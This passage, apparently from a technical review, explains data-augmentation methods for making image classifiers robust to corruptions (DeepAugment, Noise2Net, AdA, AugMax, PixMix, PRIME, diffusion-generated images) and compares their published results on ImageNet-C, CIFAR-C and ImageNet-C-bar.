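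CAE and EDSR are both small networks. In the versions that Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) used for *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, CAE has about 2.2 million weights (adjustable numbers) and EDSR about 1.4 million, compared with 25.5 million in ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues call their choice of these two networks arbitrary.

### How the damage works

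For each of the two networks, the program goes through the training set one picture at a time:

1. **Load.** It loads the network's trained weights.
2. **Damage the weights.** It picks a random subset of operations from a list and applies them. They include changing the sign of weights, setting them to zero, and transposing them, which swaps the rows and columns of a filter.
3. **Disturb the signals.** As the picture passes through the network, the program also alters the signals between layers. For example, it may flip them, change the sign of a random part of them, or set some to zero.
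4. **Save.** It stores the resulting picture with the original label.

The program draws new signal disturbances for every image but reuses the same damaged weights for about 20 images on average, because there is a 5% chance before each image that it replaces them. It makes each replacement by damaging the original trained weights, so the damage does not build up.

This produces two distorted copies of ImageNet, one from each network. The classifier trains on both copies and the clean images, about 3.8 million images in all. Each distorted image is an ordinary labeled training example, whereas AugMix uses its altered images only in the consistency loss.

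### Why the distortions depend on the picture

The effect of an altered weight depends on the image, because the weight multiplies a signal computed from that image. Gaussian noise, by contrast, is equally strong everywhere, whatever the image shows.

Suppose one layer sharpens a picture by computing $x + wd$, where $x$ is a pixel's brightness, $d$ is the difference between the pixel and the average of its neighbours, and the weight $w$ is 0.5. A pixel with a brightness of 120 whose neighbours average 100 has $d = 20$, so the unaltered layer outputs 130. If the program changes the sign of $w$, the layer outputs 110 and now blurs the picture. In a patch of even blue sky, $d$ is zero, so the sign change has no effect. A real network has many layers of such operations, so the same alteration can change fur, brickwork and sky in different ways.

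The example also suggests why the label usually remains correct. The layers mostly compute each output value from a small neighbourhood of the picture, so a damaged filter changes colours and textures but tends to leave the parts of an object in place. The undamaged weights still help reproduce the picture.

When Calian and colleagues altered the weights of the two networks, both produced local and global shifts in colour. EDSR kept fine detail, while CAE lost it and added faint grid patterns, which come from how its second half enlarges the compressed signal.

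### Results on corrupted images

The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The last two columns are average corruption errors calculated from the published results for each corruption.

| Training | Clean error | mCE (lower is better) | Three noise corruptions | Other 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 | 81.7 | 75.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 67.0 | 64.9 |
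| DeepAugment, CAE only | 23.2% | 67.0 | 60.0 | 68.3 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 23.5% | 64.0 | 55.7 | 66.3 |
| DeepAugment, both | 23.3% | 60.4 | 48.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 45.0 | 55.8 |

DeepAugment's lead over AugMix comes mostly from the noise corruptions. On the other 12 corruptions, it leads by less than two points on average, and AugMix does better on five of them, including motion blur (59 against 65) and zoom blur (64 against 76). DeepAugment never adds random noise to the pictures, but its altered networks may leave fine artificial patterns that have a similar effect in training.

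EDSR lowered the corruption error on pixelation from 77 to 46, while CAE lowered it only to 63. This may be because EDSR's original task was to restore detail to low-resolution pictures. CAE did slightly better on fog and brightness. Using both networks gave a lower mCE than using either alone, but it also meant training on two distorted copies instead of one, so the improvement could come from the larger number of distorted pictures as well as from the difference between the networks.

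Adding AugMix improved the result on every corruption except brightness, where it worsened by one point. The two methods probably complement each other because they change different things. AugMix slides, slants and rotates pictures, whereas image-to-image networks are poorly suited to moving a whole picture, as Calian and colleagues point out. Together they raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 percentage points, but clean error was slightly higher than with standard training.

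The gain was almost as large on a bigger network. ResNeXt-101, which has 88 million weights, had an mCE of 66.7 with standard training and 44.5 with DeepAugment and AugMix, while its clean error fell from 20.7% to 20.1%. Pretraining the same network on about a billion Instagram pictures gave an mCE of 51.7 and a lower clean error of 17.8%. Making the network larger helped much less on its own, as ResNet-152 with standard training had an mCE of 69.3.

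### Results from other groups

Calian and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50s on ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 pixels across to save computation. DeepAugment lowered the mCE from 82.4 to 73.0, and adding AugMix lowered it to 70.1. These gains are a little over half the size of the original ones, and clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points with DeepAugment alone. The benefit was again concentrated on noise, where actual error fell from 76.0% to 52.5%, while on the digital corruptions it fell only from 62.2% to 61.3%. DeepAugment therefore also helped on ImageNet-C when a second group tested it, but the size of the gain seems to depend on the training setup and image size.

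Results on small images are less consistent. In Calian and colleagues' tests, DeepAugment reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.4% to 11.9%, about the same as AugMix (12.3%), and the two together reached 8.0%. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports much less benefit from adding DeepAugment to AugMix:

| Accuracy | AugMix | AugMix + DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|
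| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, standard corruptions | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100, standard corruptions | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| TinyImageNet, standard corruptions | 36.1% | 36.3% |
| TinyImageNet, dissimilar corruptions | 34.0% | 38.1% |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 classes. The dissimilar corruptions are a second set that differs more from the standard ones. The largest gain in the table is on this set, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy on it fell by one point. TrivialAugment alone beat the combination on the standard corruptions of both CIFAR-100 (65.0%) and TinyImageNet (39.6%), though its edits include changes to brightness and contrast that overlap with the test corruptions.

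The results may be weaker because the distortions are more severe on small images. Yoo and Yoon found that many DeepAugment images stayed close to the originals on ImageNet, but almost none did on CIFAR-100. Calian and colleagues likewise suspected that CAE's blurring badly distorts 32-by-32-pixel images even when the change to the weights is tiny.

DeepAugment gives little protection against deliberate attacks. In Calian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it raised accuracy from 17% to 60% under an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. But accuracy fell to 24% when that limit was doubled, and was 3.5% or lower under an attack that limited the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel value.

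### Noise2Net: an untrained network

In the supplement to the 2021 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether the image-to-image network needs any training at all. Their variant, Noise2Net, has random weights and passes each picture through four blocks in a row. Each block computes

$$\text{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon\, f(x),$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $f$ is a small stack of convolutions (filters that slide across the picture) with random weights, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the distortion. The program draws $\varepsilon$ at random between 0.375 and 0.75. If a pixel has a value of 100, $f$ returns 30 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the block outputs 115. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the picture would pass through unchanged.

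An untrained network has not learned to reproduce images, so $f(x)$ alone could be unrecognisable. Adding $f(x)$ to $x$, as in a ResNet block, keeps the original image in the result.

Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch of training pictures, and new filter sizes and spacings for every pass through the data. It distorts pictures during training, so nobody has to store a distorted dataset. Doing this quickly is difficult because a network normally applies the same weights to every picture in a batch, which would give them all the same distortion. CAE and EDSR avoid this by processing pictures one at a time.

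Grouped convolutions solve this problem. The program stacks the images in a batch along the channel dimension, so five colour images with three channels each, for example, become a single input with 15 channels. An ordinary convolution would mix all 15, but a grouped convolution divides them into five groups of three and applies different random filters to each group. Each image gets its own distortion in a single pass, although in the published code the whole batch shares one value of $\varepsilon$.

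### Do the distortions need to be learned?

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the trained and untrained networks on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. All the classifiers are ResNet-50s, and the middle column shows their error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Source of the distorted pictures | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% |
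| EDSR | 7.9% | 60.3% |
| CAE | 7.6% | 58.5% |
| EDSR and CAE | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| Noise2Net | 7.2% | 57.6% |
| All three | 7.4% | 56.0% |

Noise2Net did 0.2 points better than the two trained networks together, but that is only about 60 of the 30,000 pictures, too few to show that random weights are better. Since random weights did about as well, what EDSR and CAE had learned about sharpening or compressing photographs does not seem necessary for a useful distortion.

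But the comparison changes more than whether the weights are trained. Noise2Net distorts each photograph differently in every pass through the data, while EDSR and CAE each make one distorted version that is reused throughout training. Noise2Net's greater variety might make up for worse distortions. A fairer test would use trained networks that also produce new distortions in every pass.

Trained weights may also matter mainly because they keep the picture recognisable, which Noise2Net does by adding the original back in. If so, a network does not have to learn to distort pictures, but something in its design has to preserve their content. Using all three networks together lowered the error by another 1.6 points, so they do not seem to be completely interchangeable.

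Which trained network did better also depends on the test. EDSR gave the lower mCE on ImageNet-C, while CAE gave the lower error on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues reported Noise2Net's results only for ImageNet-R, so there is less evidence that untrained networks help with noise, blur and other corruptions.

### Costs

AugMix makes an altered picture with at most nine simple edits, while DeepAugment has to pass the picture through a neural network. It does this only once for each distorted copy, before training starts, so the classifier can train at normal speed, although the combined dataset is three times as large.

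Storing the distorted copies takes a lot of space. *ImageNet_CAE_preprocessed_part2* (2026), uploaded to the research archive Zenodo in March 2026, is one part of a copy of ImageNet distorted in this way and takes up 31.0 GB. Sharing such files means other researchers don't have to process the images themselves, but everyone who uses them trains on the same fixed distortions. Noise2Net avoids storing copies by doing extra computation at every training step.

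DeepAugment also takes manual work to set up. Calian and colleagues counted 9 hand-written operations for CAE's weights and 17 for EDSR's, and noted that writing them requires detailed knowledge of each network. A different network may need a new list. Hendrycks and colleagues say they did not choose the operations carefully or tune them, which suggests that the exact list may not matter much.

A harder problem is that nothing guarantees that the object remains recognisable. Calian and colleagues worked out conditions under which an idealised DeepAugment would succeed, for a problem with two classes. If $c_\phi(x)$ is the picture that a network with damaged weights $\phi$ makes from $x$, and $f^*$ is a classifier that is always right, then every distortion used in training must satisfy

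$$f^*(c_\phi(x)) = f^*(x).$$

The distortions must also cover every corruption that will later appear in the classifier's inputs. If both conditions hold, the classifier's expected error on those corruptions approaches zero as the training set grows.

To test how realistic the second condition is, Calian and colleagues searched for changes to the weights of EDSR and CAE that would reproduce the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Both networks could closely imitate most of the corruptions, but not brightness or snow. This deliberate search shows what altered networks can produce, but random alterations may rarely produce the same effects.

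The first condition is easy to break. For example, setting all the weights of a simple network to zero produces a blank picture, which DeepAugment would still label "dog" if the original showed a dog. Calian and colleagues' own method looks for the most harmful weight changes, but it limits their size and weakens any distortion that makes a picture too unlike the original.

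## Later methods: worst-case search, synthetic patterns and generated images

AugMix and DeepAugment choose their distortions at random, so a classifier may already handle many of the images they produce. From 2021, some researchers searched for the distortions that a classifier handles worst. Others mixed in patterns such as fractals, designed broader families of random edits, or trained on computer-generated images. The best ImageNet-C result covered here for a ResNet-50 dates from 2021, and many of the later records are for much smaller images.

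### AdA: searching for harmful weights

AdversarialAugment, or AdA, is the method that Calian and colleagues developed. Like DeepAugment, it passes photographs through an image-to-image network with altered weights. But where DeepAugment picks from hand-written operations, AdA calculates which small changes to the weights would make the classifier most wrong. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\, y\big)\Big] \quad \text{with } \frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2} \le \nu \text{ for every layer } i,$$

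where $c_\phi$ is the image-to-image network, $\delta$ is the change to its weights, and $\nu$ limits the size of that change. For each training picture, the program does the following:

1. **Start.** It makes a small random change to the weights in each layer.
2. **Push.** It calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would increase the classifier's loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction.
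3. **Limit.** If the total change to a layer is too large, it scales the change back.
4. **Repeat.** It takes ten such steps on CIFAR-10, or three on ImageNet to save computation.
5. **Train.** It gives the resulting picture to the classifier with the original label and adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss.

The first four steps are the inner optimisation, which makes the picture harder. The fifth is the outer optimisation, which makes the classifier better.

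Without limits, the search could erase the object. One limit, $\nu$, caps the change to a layer's weights as a fraction of their length, treating the weights as one long vector. Calian and colleagues found that $\nu = 0.015$ worked well on CIFAR-10. At that setting, if the weights have a length of 20, the change can have a length of at most 0.3. A second check uses the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures' local brightness, contrast and structure. If a distorted picture is too unlike the original, the program blends the two until the difference is acceptable.

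These limits did not always prevent AdA from damaging small images. With CAE, the compression network from DeepAugment, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 75.2% and barely changed the error on corrupted images. With EDSR, the super-resolution network, it raised clean accuracy to 93.4% and cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.4% to 15.5%.

On ImageNet, Calian and colleagues also used a network that fills in missing pixels and another that compresses images. All the ResNet-50s below were trained on images reduced to 128 pixels across.

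| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE (lower is better) | Error on digital corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 82.4 | 62.2% |
| AdA, four networks | 73.2% | 75.0 | 48.6% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 71.6% | 70.1 | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix + AdA, EDSR only | 72.0% | 64.3 | 48.2% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix + AdA, four networks | 69.3% | 62.9 | 44.3% |

AdA was weaker than DeepAugment when used alone but improved the combination by about seven points. Most of the improvement was on the digital corruptions, where DeepAugment had barely helped. Error on noise and blur fell by less than three points each, and error on weather did not fall. Most of the gain appeared with EDSR alone, which DeepAugment already uses, so the search itself probably helped. Using all four networks lowered the mCE by another 1.4 points but also lowered clean accuracy by nearly three points.

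The search takes a lot of computation because each step runs both the image-to-image network and the classifier, then backpropagates the loss through both. DeepAugment needs only one pass per distorted image.

### AugMax: searching for a harmful mixture

Searching over far fewer numbers takes less computation. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) kept AugMix's random edits and searched only for the most harmful way to average the results. For each picture, the program adjusts four numbers, compared with about 1.4 million weights in EDSR: the weights of the three edited copies and the proportion in which it blends their mixture with the original.

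Averaging limits how far the search can change an image. The three weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the blending proportion must lie between 0 and 1, so every pixel stays between its lowest and highest values in the original and the three edited copies. The search can still remove the original from the mixture entirely, but the edited copies come from short chains of random edits and usually remain recognisable.

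Wang and colleagues also tried searching over the edits themselves, for example by choosing the most harmful angle of rotation, but harder images helped only when much of the process remained random. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix reached 62.7% accuracy and AugMax, which searches over the mixing, reached 64.0%. Searching over the strength of the edits while mixing at random gave 56.9%. Searching over both gave 38.7%, below the 48.5% from standard training.

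Part of AugMax's gain over AugMix comes from a change Wang and colleagues made to the network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals. The new layers keep separate statistics for clean and altered pictures, and normalize half of the channels within each picture instead of across a batch. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet reached 89.0% accuracy with AugMix, 89.7% with AugMix and the new layers, and 90.7% with the complete AugMax method, so the layers account for a little under half of the gain.

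On ImageNet, AugMax's improvement over AugMix almost disappeared. A ResNet-18 had an mCE of 83.1 with AugMix and 82.6 with AugMax, or 69.3 and 68.5 when each was combined with DeepAugment. With AugMax, clean accuracy was slightly lower in both cases, and each pass through the data took about 45% longer than with AugMix. Full adversarial training took about ten times as long as AugMix.

### PixMix: fractals and several measures of safety

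In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) argued that augmentations should add structure as well as randomness. Pure noise has no structure, whereas fractals have detailed patterns that repeat at different scales. They collected 14,230 fractal images from the art website DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images designed to activate a particular part of a neural network as strongly as possible.

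PixMix starts with either the training photograph or a lightly edited copy. It then carries out up to four rounds of mixing, two on average. In each round, it picks either another edited copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection, and combines it with the current image by addition or multiplication. In simplified form, these operations are

$$a\,x + b\,z \qquad \text{and} \qquad x^a z^b,$$

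where $x$ is a pixel's brightness in the current image, $z$ is its brightness in the picture being mixed in, and $a$ and $b$ are random. If $x = 0.64$, $z = 0.25$ and both $a$ and $b$ are 0.5, addition gives 0.445 and multiplication gives 0.4. The label stays the same because a fractal does not belong to any of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues judged PixMix on five measures because earlier methods had often improved one and worsened another. The table shows results for CIFAR-100. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to have low confidence on unrelated pictures. The anomaly score measures how well the classifier's confidence separates such pictures from ordinary ones, and a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

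| Measure | Standard | AugMix, no consistency loss | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted images | 50.0% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 30.5% |
| Changed answers between frames | 10.7% | 6.5% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Error under attack | 96.8% | 95.6% | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Calibration error | 31.2% | 18.8% | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Anomaly score (higher is better) | 77.7 | 84.9 | 90.3 | 89.3 |

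PixMix improved all five, but its error under attack was still 92.9%, which is almost no protection. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced the accuracy of every method tested to zero.

PixMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 78.2 to 65.8 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.6%. AugMix reached an mCE of 71.0 in the same test, but Hendrycks and colleagues ran it without its consistency loss, which needs at least three times the memory. The full version of AugMix improved mCE by 11 to 12 points in its original tests, about as much as PixMix did. PixMix's main advantage over full AugMix on ImageNet-C may therefore be that it needs less memory.

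When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the fractals and feature visualizations with ordinary pictures from the internet, they kept about four fifths of the improvement on corrupted images, with an error of 34.5% on CIFAR-100-C. Clean accuracy was slightly better with the internet pictures. The fractals and feature visualizations helped more with calibration, giving an error of 8.1%, compared with 12.9% for the internet pictures.

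*MoireDB* (2025) points out that some of the fractal art in PixMix is protected by copyright, which makes commercial use of the method questionable. It proposes interference patterns generated from formulas instead. *S²-FracMix* (2026) adds fractals only to the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier, and reports better results than PixMix on all five measures. Its error under attack was 89.2%. Increasing its library from 100 fractals to 400 changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so a classifier does not seem to need a large variety of fractals.

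### PRIME: designed randomness

AugMix took its edits from AutoAugment. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) instead designed three broad families of random edits for *PRIME*. They fixed the typical strength and smoothness of the edits in each family and made everything else as unpredictable as possible, following the principle of maximum entropy.

- **Frequency:** a random filter adds a weighted sum of nearby pixels to each pixel, which can blur or sharpen the picture.
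- **Space:** a random wave-like pattern determines how far each pixel moves, so nearby pixels move by similar amounts and the picture bends smoothly.
- **Colour:** a random curve changes the brightness values in each colour channel.

The formula for the colour edit is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{n=0}^{K} \beta_n \sin(\pi n x),$$

where $x$ is a pixel value between 0 and 1, each $\beta_n$ is a random number drawn from a bell curve, and $K$ controls how jagged the curve can be. With only the $n = 1$ term and $\beta_1 = 0.1$, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.6, while 0 and 1 stay the same. Modas and colleagues used values of $n$ up to about 500. At such high values, two nearly equal shades can become quite different, which makes a smooth surface look grainy.

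PRIME applies short chains of these edits to copies of the photograph, then averages the copies with the original, as AugMix does. It limits distortion less formally than AdA does. Modas and colleagues looked at sample pictures and chose the greatest strength that left the content recognisable.

They tested each family by training a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The figures are accuracies on corrupted images.

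| Edits | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 27.3% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Frequency | 64.1% | 60.7% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 72.9% |
| Space | 53.8% | 30.1% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Colour | 59.9% | 67.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 67.1% |
| All three | 68.8% | 78.8% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

Frequency edits helped most overall, and colour edits helped most with noise. Modas and colleagues left out added noise to comply with the benchmark's rule, but observed that mixtures of colour edits look much like noise.

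With a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet, PRIME reached an mCE of 57.5 without a consistency loss, compared with 60.4 for DeepAugment and 65.3 for AugMix. Combining PRIME with DeepAugment lowered the mCE to 51.3. On the 100 classes, training with PRIME took only 1.27 times as long as standard training, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix.

PRIME also helps show how much accuracy a method loses by storing distorted copies, as DeepAugment does, instead of making new ones throughout training. On the 100 classes, accuracy on corrupted images was about 65% with one stored copy of each picture, 67.2% with four, and 68.8% with new copies made throughout training.

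### Training on generated images

Training on generated images also adds variety. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. If the model is given a class as input, that class serves as the new image's label.

In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, published in December 2025, Siedel and colleagues combined a million such images with style transfer. They suspected that generated images have realistic shapes but flawed textures, and that a painting's style could cover up the flaws. About half of the training images in each pass through the data were generated ones. They repainted some of the real and generated images in styles taken from 1,000 paintings, and also applied TrivialAugment's random edits.

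Repainting the generated images worsened their score on the usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares their features with those of real photographs. On CIFAR-100, repainting half of them raised the distance from 3.3 to 13.1, but this proportion also gave the best accuracy on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
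| Standard | 48.8% | 24.6% | 62.0% |
| Generated images | 52.0% | 33.7% | 73.4% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9% | 39.4% | 68.0% |
| TrivialAugment + style transfer | 70.1% | 44.4% | 68.1% |
| All three | 71.6% | 48.0% | 73.1% |

Most of the robustness came from the edits and the repainting. Adding generated images raised accuracy by another 1.5 points on CIFAR-100-C and 3.6 points on TinyImageNet-C.

With longer training, and with noise and random erasing added on the CIFAR datasets, Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. NoisyMix, the previous leader, reached 92.8% and 72.8% when they trained it for the same time. For TinyImageNet-C, they report 50.86% in the abstract and 50.15% in the results table, both far above NoisyMix's 41.3%. These results are the best of three runs, so a typical run would score slightly lower. Some of TrivialAugment's edits also overlap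 with the test corruptions.

Some popular augmentations did not combine well with this method. Adding Mixup and CutMix lowered accuracy on all three corrupted datasets, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. AugMix's consistency loss raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it by 0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on TinyImageNet-C. Noise and random erasing helped on the two CIFAR datasets but not on TinyImageNet-C.

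The comparison with other methods also depends on the generator's training data. The generated images for TinyImageNet came from a diffusion model trained on the full ImageNet dataset, which has many more photographs than TinyImageNet, so the classifier could benefit indirectly from photographs that classifiers trained with other methods did not have. This may explain why generated images alone raised clean accuracy by 11 points on TinyImageNet but only by about one point on CIFAR-10. The generator may also have trained on some of TinyImageNet's test images, since they come from ImageNet. The style-transfer network used on all three datasets had also trained on ImageNet.

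Siedel and colleagues tuned their settings on a fifth of the training pictures, which they held back from the classifier. But the generator had already been trained on those pictures, so its images resembled them. The researchers acknowledge that this inflated their validation scores and led them to overestimate the best share of generated images.

### The best results without web-scale data

*Suppress and Diversify*, published in August 2026, reports more recent results for full-size ImageNet photographs. Its method changes the network's filters instead of the training images. Early in training, it keeps the half of the first-layer filters whose outputs change least when an image is altered. It replaces the other half with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the ones it kept, then freezes the layer.

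This lowered a standard ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4. The table compares it with the strongest augmentations, using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The "modern recipe" uses 600 epochs of training and includes TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing.

| Training | Year | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment + PRIME | 2021 | 75.5% | 51.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 2020 | 75.8% | 53.6 |
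| PRIME | 2021 | 77.0% | 57.5 |
| Modern recipe + Suppress and Diversify | 2026 | 79.5% | 61.5 |
| PixMix | 2021 | 77.4% | 65.8 |
| Modern recipe | 2026 | 80.7% | 66.5 |

DeepAugment with PRIME has the lowest mCE, but the modern recipe is about five points more accurate on clean photographs. *Suppress and Diversify* does not compare its method with DeepAugment, PRIME or PixMix, so its improvements over other methods do not show that it is the best overall. The method also selects filters using contrast changes and added noise, which both resemble test corruptions. In a trial with a ResNet-18, selecting them using inverted bright pixels instead gave less than half the gain.

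Larger networks do better, but the older augmentations remain competitive with them too. ConvNeXt-base, a newer design, reached an mCE of 50.7 with the modern recipe and *Suppress and Diversify*. A ResNeXt-101 of about the same size had reached 44.5 with DeepAugment and AugMix.

Siedel and colleagues have the best results among these methods on small images, but they did not test on images larger than TinyImageNet's 64 by 64 pixels. Rankings on small images do not always hold on larger ones. AugMax beat AugMix by up to three points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 0.4 on ImageNet-C. By contrast, adding AdA to DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C only from 7.99% to 7.83%, but it lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C by seven points.

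## Did the augmentations resemble the test corruptions?

The rule for ImageNet-C forbids training on its 15 corruptions, and AugMix leaves out edits such as contrast and brightness to comply with it. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) argued that such precautions are not enough, because an augmentation can produce nearly the same picture as a corruption without sharing any of its code. Mintun and colleagues measured how closely augmentations resembled the test corruptions, then built a second benchmark from corruptions that looked different. Every augmentation they tested helped less on the new benchmark than on the old one.

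### Motion blur from shifted copies

In their first experiment, they trained several networks on the small images of CIFAR-10. Each network used only one kind of edit, such as sliding the picture sideways or inverting its bright pixels. As in AugMix, a program made several randomly edited copies of each picture and averaged them. None of the networks trained on motion blur. Those trained with geometric edits still handled it much better than an ordinary network did, but colour edits did not help.

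Motion blur occurs when a moving camera records the same object at several positions in one exposure. Averaging copies of a picture shifted by different amounts has almost the same effect. For example, a row of pixels with one bright dot might have the values 0, 0, 90, 0 and 0. Averaging it with one copy shifted a pixel to the left and another shifted a pixel to the right gives 0, 30, 30, 30 and 0, the same result as a short sideways blur. This probably explains much of AugMix's gain on motion blur.

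### Minimal sample distance

Mintun and colleagues compared augmentations with corruptions by how each changes the features a network computes from a picture. Comparing pixel values would miss many resemblances, because two copies of a picture with different random noise look alike to a person but differ at almost every pixel.

They used a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only standard augmentation. Its last hidden layer, just before it chooses a label, turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. The position of a transformation $t$ in this "feature space" is the average change that it makes to the list:

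$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big],$$

where the average is over 100 fixed pictures. Two transformations are close together if they change the list in similar ways, however different their code is.

An augmentation scheme draws its edits at random, so they form a cloud of points. The distance from the centre of this cloud to the centre of the corruption's cloud predicts error poorly. In one trial, each training picture had either impulse noise or motion blur, and the test pictures had impulse noise. As the share of training pictures with impulse noise fell, the distance between the centres grew steadily, but test error hardly changed until that share was close to zero, because a network can learn to handle noise from a few noisy examples.

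Mintun and colleagues therefore measured the distance from the corruption to the nearest augmentation in a large sample. They called this the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\|.$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations from it, and $p_c$ is the corruption, whose position is averaged over 100 random versions.

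For example, suppose that feature space has two dimensions and a corruption lies at (4, 0). A broad scheme produces the points (4, 1), (−4, 3) and (0, −4). Their centre is (0, 0), at a distance of 4 from the corruption, but the nearest point is only 1 away. A narrow scheme that always produces (2, 0) has a closer centre, at a distance of 2, but its nearest point is also 2 away. If a network can learn enough from occasional examples near the corruption, the broad scheme should work better.

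### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

To test whether this distance predicts error, Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the $2^9 = 512$ schemes that can be formed by combining the nine edits used in AugMix. They tested each network on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption, they calculated the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if the schemes fall in the same order on both measures and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

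For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the correlation ranged from 0.65 (snow) to 0.90 (impulse noise). It was much lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggested that brightness is a single simple property that already varies a lot between pictures, so their feature space may represent it badly. Using a different network to define the feature space gave similar results, including low correlations for the same three corruptions.

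The correlation alone does not prove that resemblance matters, because a scheme with more edits is likely to resemble more corruptions and might also make a network better at everything. Results for two individual edits strengthen the case. Including solarizing, which inverts bright pixels, brought schemes closer to impulse noise and lowered their error on it, but did not bring them closer to motion blur. Including sideways shifts brought schemes closer to motion blur and lowered their error on that corruption, but did not bring them closer to impulse noise.

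The other result comes from training on fixed subsets of AugMix's own augmentations. Normal training produces about five million different augmentations, but a random 1,000 worked just as well. The 100 or so closest to the test corruptions beat full AugMix, though only by around one point. Using the most distant ones instead raised error by about five points. All the subsets came from the same scheme, so its breadth cannot explain this difference. The results also suggest that a scheme can include many irrelevant augmentations without raising error much, as long as a few resemble each corruption.

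Published augmentations mostly followed the same pattern. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and also to frosted-glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so looks grainy. AutoAugment, which includes contrast changes, was close to the contrast corruption. Fog was an exception, since AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict its error on fog.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If an augmentation's gains depend on resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, based on image filters and noise patterns that they found online. They selected ten of them as follows:

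1. **Match the difficulty.** A program assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five severities. It accepted only those on which an ordinary network's error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
2. **Measure the distance.** For each candidate, it calculated how far the new corruptions were, on average, from the nearest ImageNet-C corruption.
3. **Rank the corruptions.** It chose the ten that contributed most to this distance.

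Without the first step, the program would probably have picked the most severe distortions, since these tend to be far from everything else. The procedure used only standard augmentation, and Mintun and colleagues settled on it before looking at how other augmentations performed, so they did not select corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

The result is ImageNet-C-bar, usually written with a bar over the C. Its corruptions include several kinds of patterned noise, stripes of a single frequency, concentric waves, sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and a distortion like the view through rippling water. The CIFAR-10 version has a partly different set of ten corruptions.

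### How much of each gain survived

The table shows error rates for ResNet-50. The gains are reductions in error compared with standard training. The last column, calculated from the published results, is the gain on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the gain on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on each, in points | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
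| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 and 6.7 | 58% |
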